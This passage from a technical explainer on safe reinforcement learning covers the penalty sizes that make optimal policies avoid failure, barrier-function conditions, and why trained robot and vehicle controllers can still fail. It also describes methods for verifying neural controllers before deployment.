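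Once p is large enough, staying beats leaving everywhere, so no failing policy can be optimal. The returns of safe policies do not depend on p, so the penalty does not change their ranking either. Setting the two bounds equal gives the threshold:

p\* = [R_doom(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − J_min] / γᵀ.

R_doom is the largest reward available in a doomed state, R_out is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside it. In general the formula gives only an upper bound on the penalty needed, so a smaller one may be enough.

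The proof also implies that raising the penalty beyond the threshold adds no clearance. A policy that passes a pillar with a millimetre to spare incurs no penalty, so the penalty gives it no incentive to move farther away. An experiment in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* is consistent with this. Raising the robot arm's collision penalty from 0.2 per step to 5 or 10, with ten random seeds each, did not reproduce the clearance that a distance-based term had given. The theorem does not strictly apply to the arm, which could not observe everything relevant, and a still larger penalty might have produced a different result.

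### The threshold in numbers

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is 0, and a doomed system fails within 20 steps. The last assumption holds for the braking car, which needs two seconds to stop from 4 m/s. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a doomed car that brakes fully hits the wall within 20 steps.

At γ = 0.99, the possible rewards before failure add up to 19.03, and the one-step difference adds 1.01. Dividing the total by 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 gives a threshold of about 24.5. At γ = 0.8, the rewards add up to only 4.95, but the divisor is 0.0115, so the threshold rises to about 538. The table includes shorter and longer times to failure.

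| γ | Failure within 5 steps | Within 20 steps | Within 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 24.5 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 8.2 | 39.7 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 743 |
| 0.8 | 15.1 | 538 | 47,000 |

A lower discount factor γ requires a larger penalty, because the penalty is discounted for every step between the failure and the decision that caused it. At γ = 0.8, a penalty of 100 that arrives 20 steps later counts for about 1.2, less than the rewards the agent can collect on the way. The last column is for a car with a top speed of 8 m/s, which can be doomed for twice as long.

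A longer horizon can raise the threshold as well as lower it. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses one point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the edge, it gains one point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. Let τ be its horizon in seconds, so that a reward t seconds away has weight e^(−t/τ). Their formula gives a threshold of 59 for τ = 0.2, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 5.4 for τ = 10. The threshold rises again because a long horizon puts more weight on the points the robot loses while it drives to safety.

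### Rewards that make failure attractive

Negative rewards inside the kernel are a problem because failure ends them, as in the shelf robot example. In the 20-step example at γ = 0.99, subtracting one point from every reward, with the task otherwise unchanged, lowers the worst safe value from 0 to −100 and raises the threshold from 24.5 to 123.5. Positive rewards in doomed states also raise the threshold, because the agent collects them on its way to failure.

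Massiani and colleagues measured both effects on a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using γ = 0.6. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough to make the best policy safe. A reward for being near the right altitude, whatever the speed, needed a penalty of 111, because it also rewarded satellites that were passing through that altitude on the way to failure. A reward that penalised high speed and thruster use needed a penalty of 136.

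Training methods that scale down all rewards when a robot breaks a constraint have a related fault. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that this also scales down the penalties for power use and jerky movement, so a robot that breaks the constraint is penalised less for both. The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, rewarding smooth, low-power movement instead of penalising the opposite, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

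### Penalising before the crash

Much of the threshold comes from the delay between the mistake and the penalty, and a barrier function can remove that delay. For the braking car, h = d − v²/4 becomes negative as soon as the car leaves the kernel. If the designer applies the penalty once at that moment instead of at the wall, the threshold is no longer divided by γᵀ. In the 20-step example, it falls from 24.5 to 20.0 at γ = 0.99 and from 538 to 6.2 at γ = 0.8.

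In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea by replacing the failure penalty with a signal they call a dynamic indicator. The signal must be zero for every action that keeps the system in the kernel and become positive at some point on every trajectory from the kernel to failure. They note that an earlier response can lower the penalty required.

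The barrier residual does not meet this definition. At 6 m and 4 m/s, with α = 0.5, coasting for one more step leaves the car well inside the kernel, but the residual is −3. A residual penalty therefore applies to some safe actions. It takes effect even earlier, but the best policy may then be more cautious than the task requires. The theorem's second conclusion, that the policy is also optimal for the constrained task, then no longer follows. The same happens when h describes a safe set smaller than the kernel.

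In continuous time and under smoothness conditions, a sufficiently penalised task also yields a control barrier function for the whole kernel. Massiani and colleagues show that the task's value function minus a suitable constant is such a function. In principle, solving the penalised problem exactly would therefore produce the barrier that designers struggle to write down.

### A per-step version

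Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach almost the same threshold with a different penalty. They treat failure as a state the system never leaves and charge C at every step from then on. If failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, the best policy takes only safe actions when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Their stated assumption counts H from the first doomed state, but their proof counts it from the action before it, so 20 steps in the earlier example become H = 21. With rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 0.235 at γ = 0.99 and 107 at γ = 0.8. Discounted to the moment of failure and summed over all later steps, these penalties total 23.5 and 537. Each total is one less than the corresponding figure from Massiani and colleagues, whose formula allows one more reward in the failure state itself.

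This bound needs only the range of rewards, the discount factor and a guess at H, so a training program can compute it as it runs. Thomas and colleagues did this with a learned model of the dynamics, so the agent could learn from predicted failures without causing all of them. They used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 on four simulated robots, with five seeds each. The method earned returns similar to or higher than those of several model-free safe learning algorithms, with a fraction of the violations during training. Setting C to zero increased violations, so the learned model alone does not explain the improvement.

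### When some risk is allowed

The theorem does not extend to cases where the designer accepts a small chance of failure. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example that has two states, one safe and one failed. In the safe state, the agent can stay, which earns a reward of 0, or leave, which earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure. They use γ = 0.1 and allow a discounted risk of at most 0.01. If we treat this as a single choice, leaving with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1.

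With a penalty p, the agent maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

No penalty makes θ = 0.1, the policy the designer wanted, the only best choice. Below p = 10 the best choice is always to leave, and above 10 it is always to stay. At exactly 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so a policy that fails every time does as well as θ = 0.1.

A fixed penalty per failure cannot express a limit that permits some risk. The best policy under such a limit often has to choose at random between risky and safe actions, and an agent that maximises reward has a reason to do so only when the actions are equally good. Requiring zero risk avoids this problem because it only restricts the agent to actions that keep it in the kernel. The exact penalty on expected cost in the previous section can handle a limit above zero because it applies only to the excess over the limit.

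### When no action is perfectly safe

The proof relies on safe policies never paying the penalty. With random dynamics, every policy may pay it sometimes. Suppose a delivery robot has three options:

| Option | Reward | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 20 | 2% |
| Slow route | 10 | 1% |
| Waiting by the road | 0 | 0.5% |

The best policy takes the fast route if the penalty is below 1,000, takes the slow route between 1,000 and 2,000, and waits above 2,000. Raising the penalty is no longer harmless, because it changes how much task performance the robot gives up to reduce risk. The theorem does not determine how bad a crash is, so the designer has to decide.

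If the disturbances are bounded, Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to the states from which a policy can avoid failure under every possible disturbance, although they do not prove this. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the viability kernel in this stricter way. If no such states exist, Massiani and colleagues expect a failure penalty to harm performance on the task, and they recommend a bound on risk instead. An infinite penalty would also no longer distinguish between policies. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies a similar argument to training language models, points out that every policy incurs the infinite penalty if none can satisfy the constraint.

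Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which good actions have a failure probability below p (here a probability, not the penalty) and bad actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequality requires qγᴴ > p. However, they note that q cannot exceed p under their definitions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty can then satisfy the inequality. The argument works only if good actions are clearly less likely to lead to failure than bad ones. If good actions fail at most 1% of the time and bad ones at least half the time within 21 steps, a penalty of about 1.5 per step is enough at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8 no penalty is enough, because 0.5 × 0.8²¹ is about 0.0046, which is less than 0.01.

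Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, change the goal instead. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible, even if that is still high. For tasks without discounting that always end, they prove that a reward in unsafe final states below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)D/C}

makes every optimal policy safe in this sense. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C measures control: it is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 0 and D = 100, the bound is −100 if C = 1 and −1,000 if C = 0.1. The less the agent's choices affect the outcome, the larger the penalty has to be. Taken literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so C is only useful when it compares policies that differ in safety. The bound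 can also be larger than necessary, since a penalty without the factor D was enough in their own four-state example.

Since D and C are hard to measure, their algorithm instead uses the difference between the lowest and highest values its critic has estimated. In a simulated navigation task where touching a hazard ended the episode, it failed far less often than an ordinary algorithm and two constrained ones with a cost limit of zero, but its policy was very cautious and earned lower returns. For a system that must run for a long time, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another weaker goal, a kernel of states from which some policy stays safe for a fixed number of steps with high probability.

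### Smooth dynamics and slow failures

The theorem also requires a bound on the time to failure, and many smooth models have none. For example, if a pole's tilt x grows at the rate x − u and the motor can supply at most u = 1, the pole can recover or hold its position up to x = 1. It fails at x = 2. With the motor at full power, it takes 4.6 seconds to fail from x = 1.01 and 9.2 seconds from x = 1.0001. This time grows without limit as the starting tilt approaches x = 1, the edge of the kernel. The discounted penalty therefore approaches zero at the edge, where the proof requires a gap between doomed and safe states.

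Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth systems in continuous time need a different condition, which they do not provide. Simulating the pole in discrete steps would not by itself restore the bound, because the tilt could still start arbitrarily close to 1. Their satellite calculation has a bound because it also divides the states into a finite grid.

They argue that the assumption is still realistic for many machines. A common model of walking predicts that some robots would take infinitely many steps to fall, whereas real ones fall quickly or recover within a couple of steps. Such a model can be good enough for control and still be wrong about a robot on the verge of falling. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a designer has to justify the time bound from knowledge of the machine rather than from the equations alone.

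### Training that rewards randomness

Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms add the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, to the reward. A constant called the temperature sets how much entropy counts. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), where Q includes future entropy as well as reward. The exponential is never zero, so even a very bad action keeps some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues point out that no finite penalty can make such a policy completely safe.

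A finite penalty can make unsafe actions as rare as the designer likes. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one, and the safe action's Q-value is 5 higher. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the unsafe action 0.67% of the time. Widening the gap to 10 cuts this to 0.0045%, but doubling the temperature brings it back to 0.67%. The sufficient penalty in the proof grows in proportion to the temperature, but only with the logarithm of the required rarity.

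Even a 0.67% risk per step still gives an agent about a 49% chance of leaving the kernel during 100 steps at its edge. But designers often have the deployed agent take the policy's most likely action instead of drawing actions at random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that when the penalty exceeds some finite value, the most likely action is safe in every state in the kernel. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions.

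They also found that entropy can make the deployed policy more robust. In a grid world with a cliff, an agent next to the edge has three safe moves instead of four, so it can collect less entropy there. At higher temperatures, its most likely path ran further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. But if the penalty stayed fixed while the temperature rose, the entropy reward eventually outweighed it and the policy became unsafe.

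To test robustness with neural networks, they trained soft actor-critic on two simulated machines without noise, then tested each policy with random disturbances added to its most likely action. The pendulum started upright and failed if it tilted past 90°, but the reward encouraged a 40° lean that its motor could not hold. The hopper, a one-legged robot, failed when it left a range of healthy postures. The table shows the average share of episodes without failure across 25 training runs, with 100 test episodes each. The largest disturbance for each machine equals the full strength of its normal control input.

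| Temperature | Pendulum, half-strength noise | Pendulum, full-strength noise | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, half-strength noise | Hopper, full-strength noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

At higher temperatures, the pendulum policy held the pole closer to upright and withstood much stronger noise. The hopper results were less clear and varied widely between training runs. Some high-temperature policies hopped more slowly, and others learned to stand still, which was safe but useless. At temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, the hopper sometimes failed even without noise, so the chosen penalty did not make every trained policy safe. Only experiments support the link between entropy and robustness, because the theorem covers only the penalty.

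Robustness to disturbances can also conflict with precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that rewarding entropy can make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions, even when algorithms without the entropy term succeed. For example, a high temperature, meaning a large weight on entropy, would be a poor choice for a racing car that must brake at one exact point.

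### The cost of very large penalties

In a deterministic system, a penalty of a million works as well as one just above the threshold if the optimum is exact, but it can work much worse when a neural network has to learn from it. Suppose a critic learns from a batch of 256 transitions, one of which is an unexpected crash with a penalty of 538. The crash contributes about 1,130 to the mean squared error, while an error of 0.1 on every other transition contributes about 0.01 in total. The update then mostly fits the crash, and the small differences between good and mediocre driving have little influence.

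Large penalties also slow learning. Thomas and colleagues found that raising C reduced violations during training but delayed improvement in the task reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw longer training times with larger penalties in a grid world with lava. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. This penalty is hard to find because the formula depends on the viability kernel and the worst safe value, which designers rarely know.

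A small penalty with heavy discounting can give some doomed states nearly the same value as safe ones. In the satellite example with no task reward, a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.6, some doomed states had a value of only about −0.005, compared with 0 for safe states. A critic with an average error of 0.01 could easily confuse the two. Raising the penalty widens this gap, but it also widens the range of values the critic has to fit. An earlier penalty or a longer horizon widens the gap without increasing the largest penalty.

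A step in the proof also fails for neural networks. The penalty leaves the values of safe states unchanged only if they can change independently of the values of doomed states, but a network uses the same parameters for both. Lowering the value of a doomed state can therefore lower the values of nearby safe states, or leave the values of some doomed states too high. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes the best policy safe when networks represent the policy and its values.

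## Why can a policy trained with these terms still fail in use?

The theorems in the earlier sections assume a policy that is exactly optimal or meets the barrier condition at every state of a correct model. A deployed machine runs a neural network trained for a finite time. It reads imperfect sensors, acts at intervals and moves among people whose behaviour nobody modelled exactly. Each of these breaks an assumption behind the guarantee. Engineers have a standard remedy for most of them, but each remedy adds its own assumption.

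### Training stops short of the optimum

A trained policy's cost depends partly on the random seed. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports three runs of PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car task, with different random seeds. After two million steps, their average costs over 20 test episodes were 3.1, 12.9 and 45.4, against a limit of 25. The run that ended with the highest average had the lowest of the three at one million steps, 20.1, so more training did not reliably help. A few bad episodes can greatly raise such an average. In the worst run, three of the 20 episodes had costs more than four times the limit.

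Failures also become harder to learn from as the policy improves, because most training batches contain no crash. But a policy that crashes in one episode out of 1,000 would still cause about ten crashes a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 daily trips.

The usual remedy for a sparse safety signal is a denser one, such as the barrier residual. This assumes that the barrier measures danger correctly and that the task reward does not outweigh the penalty. In Kim's crowd simulation, a policy trained with a barrier reward still collided in 15.6% of 500 episodes among 20 moving obstacles, compared with 19.4% for the policy trained without it. The difference is small enough to be partly chance.

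### Gaps between the sampled states

A network can have zero penalty on every recorded state and still violate the barrier condition at states in between. Near the boundary, even a small violation can cause a crash. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 4 m/s with h = 5 cm, so it is 4.05 m from the wall. With α = 0.5, the condition requires braking at 1.99 m/s², and the brakes can supply at most 2 m/s². If the network brakes at 1.9 m/s² whenever h is 5 cm or less, the car leaves the viability kernel about a quarter of a second later and hits the wall at roughly 0.8 m/s. The same error 6 m from the wall would do no harm, because there would still be time to correct it.

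A good policy rarely drives that close to the edge, so the training data may contain no states in this strip. Even if one sampled state in 10,000 falls there, its violation of 0.175 adds less than 0.00002 to the average penalty.

Designers can train with a margin, penalising any residual below some m > 0 instead of below zero. If the residual is at least m at every sampled state, it stays nonnegative at unsampled states nearby, provided it falls by no more than m between a sampled state and its neighbours. To ensure this, the designer needs closely spaced samples and a limit on how sharply the residual can change. The margin also reduces the space the car can use. Under full braking the car's residual is only αh, so it cannot reach a margin of 0.1 m/s when h is below 20 cm, and the car has to stay out of that strip.

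Spacing samples closely becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Ten values per variable give 100 samples for the car, which has two variables, but a trillion for a robot with twelve. Kushwaha and Biron describe high-dimensional and partially observable systems as the main obstacle to scaling up Lyapunov and barrier methods in reinforcement learning. The next section covers ways to check the conditions over a whole region.

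### Barriers that the machine cannot satisfy

A policy can also learn to satisfy its barrier condition and still fail because the barrier is wrong. Suppose a designer uses h = d, the distance to the wall, and a simplified model in which the controller sets the speed directly. The barrier condition is then v ≤ αd, where v is the speed toward the wall. With α = 0.5, a car 20 m from the wall may travel at 10 m/s. If its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so it is already certain to crash even though it has met the condition at every state so far.

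Kim argues that many safety claims are published without checking that there is always an allowed action that satisfies the condition. Without that check, the result shows only that the system is safe if a controller exists that keeps it safe.

Kim tested the effect on a simulated robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², driving among ten fixed obstacles. A program chose each action to meet a barrier condition, which for such a robot needs two constants like α. With both constants at 1 or 2, the robot had no collisions in 100 trials at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s. With both at 3 and a speed limit of 2 m/s, it collided in 31% of trials, although the program always found an action that met the condition. With both at 5 and a limit of 3 m/s, it collided in 82%. Kim adds that the trials without collisions do not prove those settings valid.

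An unsuitable barrier also weakens the reward built from it. Xu and colleagues trained ten driving policies with each of three safety rewards, on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Two were the one-step and braking-based barrier rewards from the second section, here both using exact vehicle shapes. The one-step condition can require more than the brakes and steering can deliver. On the training maps, without a safety filter, the one-step policies had 0.71 collisions per kilometre and the braking-based policies had 0.05. The one-step policies were hardly better than those trained with an ordinary time-to-collision reward, which had 0.86.

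The designer can include the braking distance in h, choose a smaller α or limit the speed, but all three remedies require knowing what the machine can do. If h is based on braking at 2 m/s² but a wet road allows only 1.6 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s takes 5 m instead of 4 m. Designing for the weakest braking avoids this problem but means driving more slowly on dry roads.

### Acting at intervals

The continuous barrier condition applies at every instant, but a digital controller picks an action and holds it for a time step Δt. Yang, Werner and colleagues bound the resulting loss for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. If the controller meets the continuous condition at every position, then after k steps

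h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The terms are as follows:

- q₀ is the starting position and q_k is the position after k steps.
- (1 − αΔt)ᵏ is the stepwise counterpart of the exponential decay e^{−αt}. The bound requires αΔt to be above 0 and no more than 1.
- μ(Δt) is the largest error, anywhere in the region where the robot moves, from treating h as a straight line during one step.
- μ(Δt)/(αΔt) is the most that these errors can add up to. Each step can lose up to μ, but every later step shrinks that loss by the factor ρ = 1 − αΔt. The total is therefore at most μ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = μ/(αΔt).

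After many steps the first term approaches zero, so at any fixed Δt the bound allows h to end up slightly negative. If the curvature of h is bounded, μ shrinks with the square of Δt, and the last term shrinks in proportion to Δt.

Suppose a robot must stay in a round arena of radius 5 m and can move at up to 2 m/s. Let h = (25 − r²)/10, where r is its distance from the centre. Near the edge, h is close to the remaining distance. The error in one step is at most 0.4Δt². With α = 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the last term is 0.08, so the robot may stray up to 8 cm over the edge, or up to 8 mm with steps of 0.01 seconds. As Δt goes to zero, the error disappears and the bound becomes the continuous one, h(0)e^{−αt}.

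Yang, Werner and colleagues conclude that continuous barrier conditions can be used directly in simulators with small enough time steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. Their theorem assumes that the robot stays in a bounded region and that the controller meets the condition exactly, which training does not ensure. The theorem also covers only the sampling times, so it does not rule out a violation between them. At 50 km/h, the speed limit in Xu and colleagues' simulations, a car moves 1.4 m between samples taken 0.1 seconds apart.

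A faster control loop reduces how far the barrier value h can fall between control updates. Alternatively, the designer can add a margin equal to the largest fall in h during one interval, which is 0.4 m for the car coasting at 4 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds. This margin is large enough only if delays in the sensors, computer and brakes never lengthen the interval.

### Disturbances

Wind, slopes and worn parts change h in ways that the model leaves out. Suppose a policy satisfies the barrier condition in the model, but disturbances can make h fall faster by up to w:

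dh/dt ≥ −αh − w.

Define g = h + w/α. Since w/α is constant, dg/dt = dh/dt ≥ −αg, which is the ordinary barrier condition for g. The calculation from the first section then gives g(t) ≥ g(0)e^{−αt}, or

h(t) ≥ −w/α + (h(0) + w/α)e^{−αt}.

The second term decays to zero, so in the long run the inequality guarantees only h ≥ −w/α. With α = 0.5 per second and w = 0.3 m/s, the policy can breach the margin by up to 0.6 m. Starting from h = 2 m, the lower bound reaches zero after about 2.9 seconds.

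For example, suppose a drone has to stay behind a line, h is its distance from the line, and a steady wind pushes it towards the line at 0.3 m/s. If its controller exactly meets the condition, the drone settles 0.6 m past the line, where the condition requires it to move back at 0.3 m/s, which cancels the wind.

A larger α reduces the breach, to 0.15 m at α = 2, but requires a stronger response close to the boundary. The formula also applies only if the machine can recover once h is negative. The drone can, but the braking car can't, because full braking only holds h steady. If a disturbance lowered the car's h at 0.3 m/s throughout a four-second stop from 8 m/s, h would fall by 1.2 m, twice what the formula gives.

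The robust version of the barrier condition requires the modelled dh/dt to be at least −αh + w, so the ordinary condition still holds if the disturbance lowers dh/dt by up to w. A constant w moves the boundary inwards from h = 0 to h = w/α. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) lets w vary with the state. It uses a statistical model to estimate the disturbance from data, as a mean plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations, and guards against the worst value in that range.

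At two standard deviations, the range covers about 95% of cases for one component of the disturbance at one state. If a system has four components with independent errors, all four lie within their ranges only about 83% of the time. The method therefore needs a statistical model with accurate uncertainty estimates and an allowed action that satisfies the condition even in the worst case. When no such action exists, Emam and colleagues let the program relax the condition with a large penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies.

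Designers can also expose the policy to disturbances in simulation by randomising friction, mass or external pushes. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that must jump a 25 cm gap while a second learned policy pushes its body with up to 30 N from any direction. Such training prepares the robot for disturbances within the chosen range, but it may still fail under a 40 N push, which is outside that range.

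*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) compares two policies on small drones, both trained from demonstrations instead of rewards. The ordinary policy was safe in 41% of simulated runs but in only three of 12 real flights. The policy trained with disturbances was safe in 73% of simulated runs and nine of 12 real flights. With only 12 flights, the ordinary policy's drop could easily be chance. However, when the researchers reran that policy in simulation from just before one real collision, the simulated drone avoided the obstacle. This suggests that differences between the simulator and the real drone contributed to the crash.

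### Sensing errors

A policy can respond only to what its sensors measure. If the car's speed is 4 m/s but the estimate is 5% too low, at 3.8 m/s, the calculated stopping distance is 3.61 m instead of 4 m. If the estimated distance to the wall is also 0.2 m too long, the car appears to have almost 0.6 m more room than it has. A designer who knows the largest possible errors can subtract their combined effect from h.

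That remedy fails when the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, because a fixed margin can't cover an obstacle left out of the calculation. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) lists missed people and a laser scanner sensitive to lighting among the limitations of its real robot. The scanner ran at six scans per second, so a person running at 2 m/s could move 33 cm between scans.

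### New roads and different behaviour

Safety terms in the reward or the constraints give no guarantee in states unlike those in training, according to Krasowski (2024) in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods*. Krasowski also notes that the future movements of other road users are uncertain, while a model of the vehicle itself is often available or can be estimated from recordings.

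Even a robot that can stop instantly needs an assumption about how obstacles move. Kim calls the change in h caused by a moving obstacle a "virtual drift", because the robot cannot control it. Suppose a person runs straight at a robot at 2 m/s and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s. The gap closes at at least 1 m/s whatever the robot does. If h is the gap and α = 0.5, no action satisfies the barrier condition once the gap is below 2 m. The robot may still be able to move aside, but the condition no longer guarantees its safety.

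Two sets of simulations tested how policies cope with such changes. Xu and colleagues tested the driving policies described above on the map they had not been trained on, again without a filter. The crowd-navigation study trained a robot among 20 people, then changed how the people behaved. Its constrained policy used PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost for entering the space around people's current and predicted positions. That space grew when the predictions became less accurate.

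| Policy | Change after training | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking-based barrier reward | New road map | 0.05 per km | 0.59 per km |
| One-step barrier reward | New road map | 0.71 per km | 1.61 per km |
| Time-to-collision reward | New road map | 0.86 per km | 1.27 per km |
| Constrained crowd policy | A fifth of people move at up to 2 m/s | 2.9% of episodes | 12.8% of episodes |
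| Unconstrained crowd policy | A fifth of people move at up to 2 m/s | 7.3% of episodes | 25.8% of episodes |
| Constrained crowd policy | People walk in tight groups | 2.9% of episodes | 5.7% of episodes |
| Constrained crowd policy | People follow a different movement model | 2.9% of episodes | 1.0% of episodes |

The braking-based reward still produced the safest driving policies on the new map, but their collision rate rose about twelvefold. Tested only on the training map, they would have looked nearly collision-free. Each reward's averages cover both maps before and after the change, so a difference in difficulty between the maps does not explain the increase. The last row shows that new conditions can also be easier than the old ones.

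Constraints other than collision avoidance have the same problem. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others of the same age group and type of diabetes. For seven of the algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth did slightly better on new patients but kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time. Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and training on a more varied group would probably have narrowed the gap.

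The usual remedy is to train under more varied conditions, which relies on those conditions including whatever the machine will meet. Another option is to continue training in the new setting, as Xu and colleagues did with policies that drove fast and collided often. Further training with the braking-based reward made these policies much safer, but they averaged 0.96 collisions per kilometre while they learned. Such collisions are harmless in a simulator, but the designer then needs an accurate simulation of the new road before the vehicle drives on it.

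A system can also adjust its safety constraint as conditions change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests this in a simulated motorway merge, where conditions such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers could change from one episode to the next. With a 30% chance of change each time, agents with no safety mechanism had a collision rate of 17.5%. A fixed constraint reduced the rate to 6.7%, and one that followed a forecast of the conditions reduced it to 0.2%. The forecast assumes that conditions change in a pattern the system can learn from earlier episodes.

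## Can a trained policy be proved safe or stable before deployment?

A trained policy can be proved safe or stable before deployment if the machine has few state variables and known equations of motion. Researchers have proved stability for neural-network controllers of machines with up to eight state variables, and have proved that a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning brings a spacecraft to its destination without breaking a speed limit. Such a proof must show that, under a stated model of the machine, the trained network's actions satisfy the barrier or Lyapunov condition at every state in a region. A loss of zero for a learned Lyapunov function shows this only at the sampled states.

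Even if V falls at every state in a box, a trajectory may leave the box and enter unchecked states. Designers therefore choose a level c such that all states with V ≤ c lie inside the box. Because V falls, a trajectory that starts in this smaller region cannot leave it.

### From grid points to a whole region

The simplest proof divides the region into small cells and checks the barrier residual at the centre of each one. It also needs a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the residual can change per unit of distance. With n state variables and cells of side s, no point in a cell lies farther than s√n/2 from the centre. The residual is therefore nonnegative throughout the cell if

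residual at the centre ≥ K · s√n/2.

For K = 10 and s = 0.01, the residual at the centre must be at least 0.07 with two state variables, 0.1 with four and 0.17 with twelve.

With h = d − v²/4, the car has no margin at the edge of its safe set even under full braking, so no grid is fine enough to verify it. A designer can instead assume the car brakes at 1.6 m/s², although it can brake at 2 m/s², and use h = d − v²/3.2. Full braking then gives a residual of 0.25v at the edge, or 1 m/s at a speed of 4 m/s, but the car must keep farther from the wall. The margin still shrinks to zero as the car comes to rest at the wall, so that corner of the safe set needs a separate argument.

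K has to be a proven limit, and the steepest change among the samples is only an estimate. A network's limit can be calculated by multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer stretches distances, but the result may be far above the true value. Three layers that each stretch distances up to fivefold give a limit of 125. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) restrict every layer during training so that the whole network stays below a limit they choose in advance.

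The number of cells is a harder problem. If each variable has a range of length 1, a spacing of 0.01 gives 100 values per variable. That makes 10⁸ cells with four variables and 10²⁴ with twelve. At a billion checks per second, the four-variable grid takes a tenth of a second and the twelve-variable grid takes about 32 million years.

Wei and colleagues reduce the work by starting with one large box and halving only the cells where the bound is inconclusive. They also use the slope at the centre of each cell, so the remaining error shrinks with the square of the cell's size. In the worst case, for n variables, ten times the precision requires 10ⁿ times as many cells with the plain bound and 10^(n/2) times as many with the slope. For six variables, that is a factor of a thousand instead of a million, but the factor still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

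### Solvers, bounds and linear regions

A solver can search directly for a counterexample. The designer gives it the negation of the claim, for instance that V fails to decrease somewhere in the region. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, which proves the claim for the whole region (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*). The solver dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so it may report a state that satisfies only a slightly loosened version of the negated claim. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats that answer as inconclusive.

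The tolerance causes problems near the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. Many methods therefore exclude a small region around the target from the check. The proof then shows that trajectories get close to the target, but not that they settle there. Hu and colleagues cover this region with a separate proof based on a linear approximation of the system.

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, through to the network's final output. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x), and the network outputs 0.3 plus the first minus the second. The output is always 0.3. But for x between 0 and 1, each neuron's range is 0 to 1, so the calculated output range is −0.7 to 1.3. If the program splits the input range into quarters, the two neurons can differ by at most 0.25 in each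 quarter, and the program can prove that the output is at least 0.05. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses tighter, straight-line bounds and splits the problem further where they are too loose.

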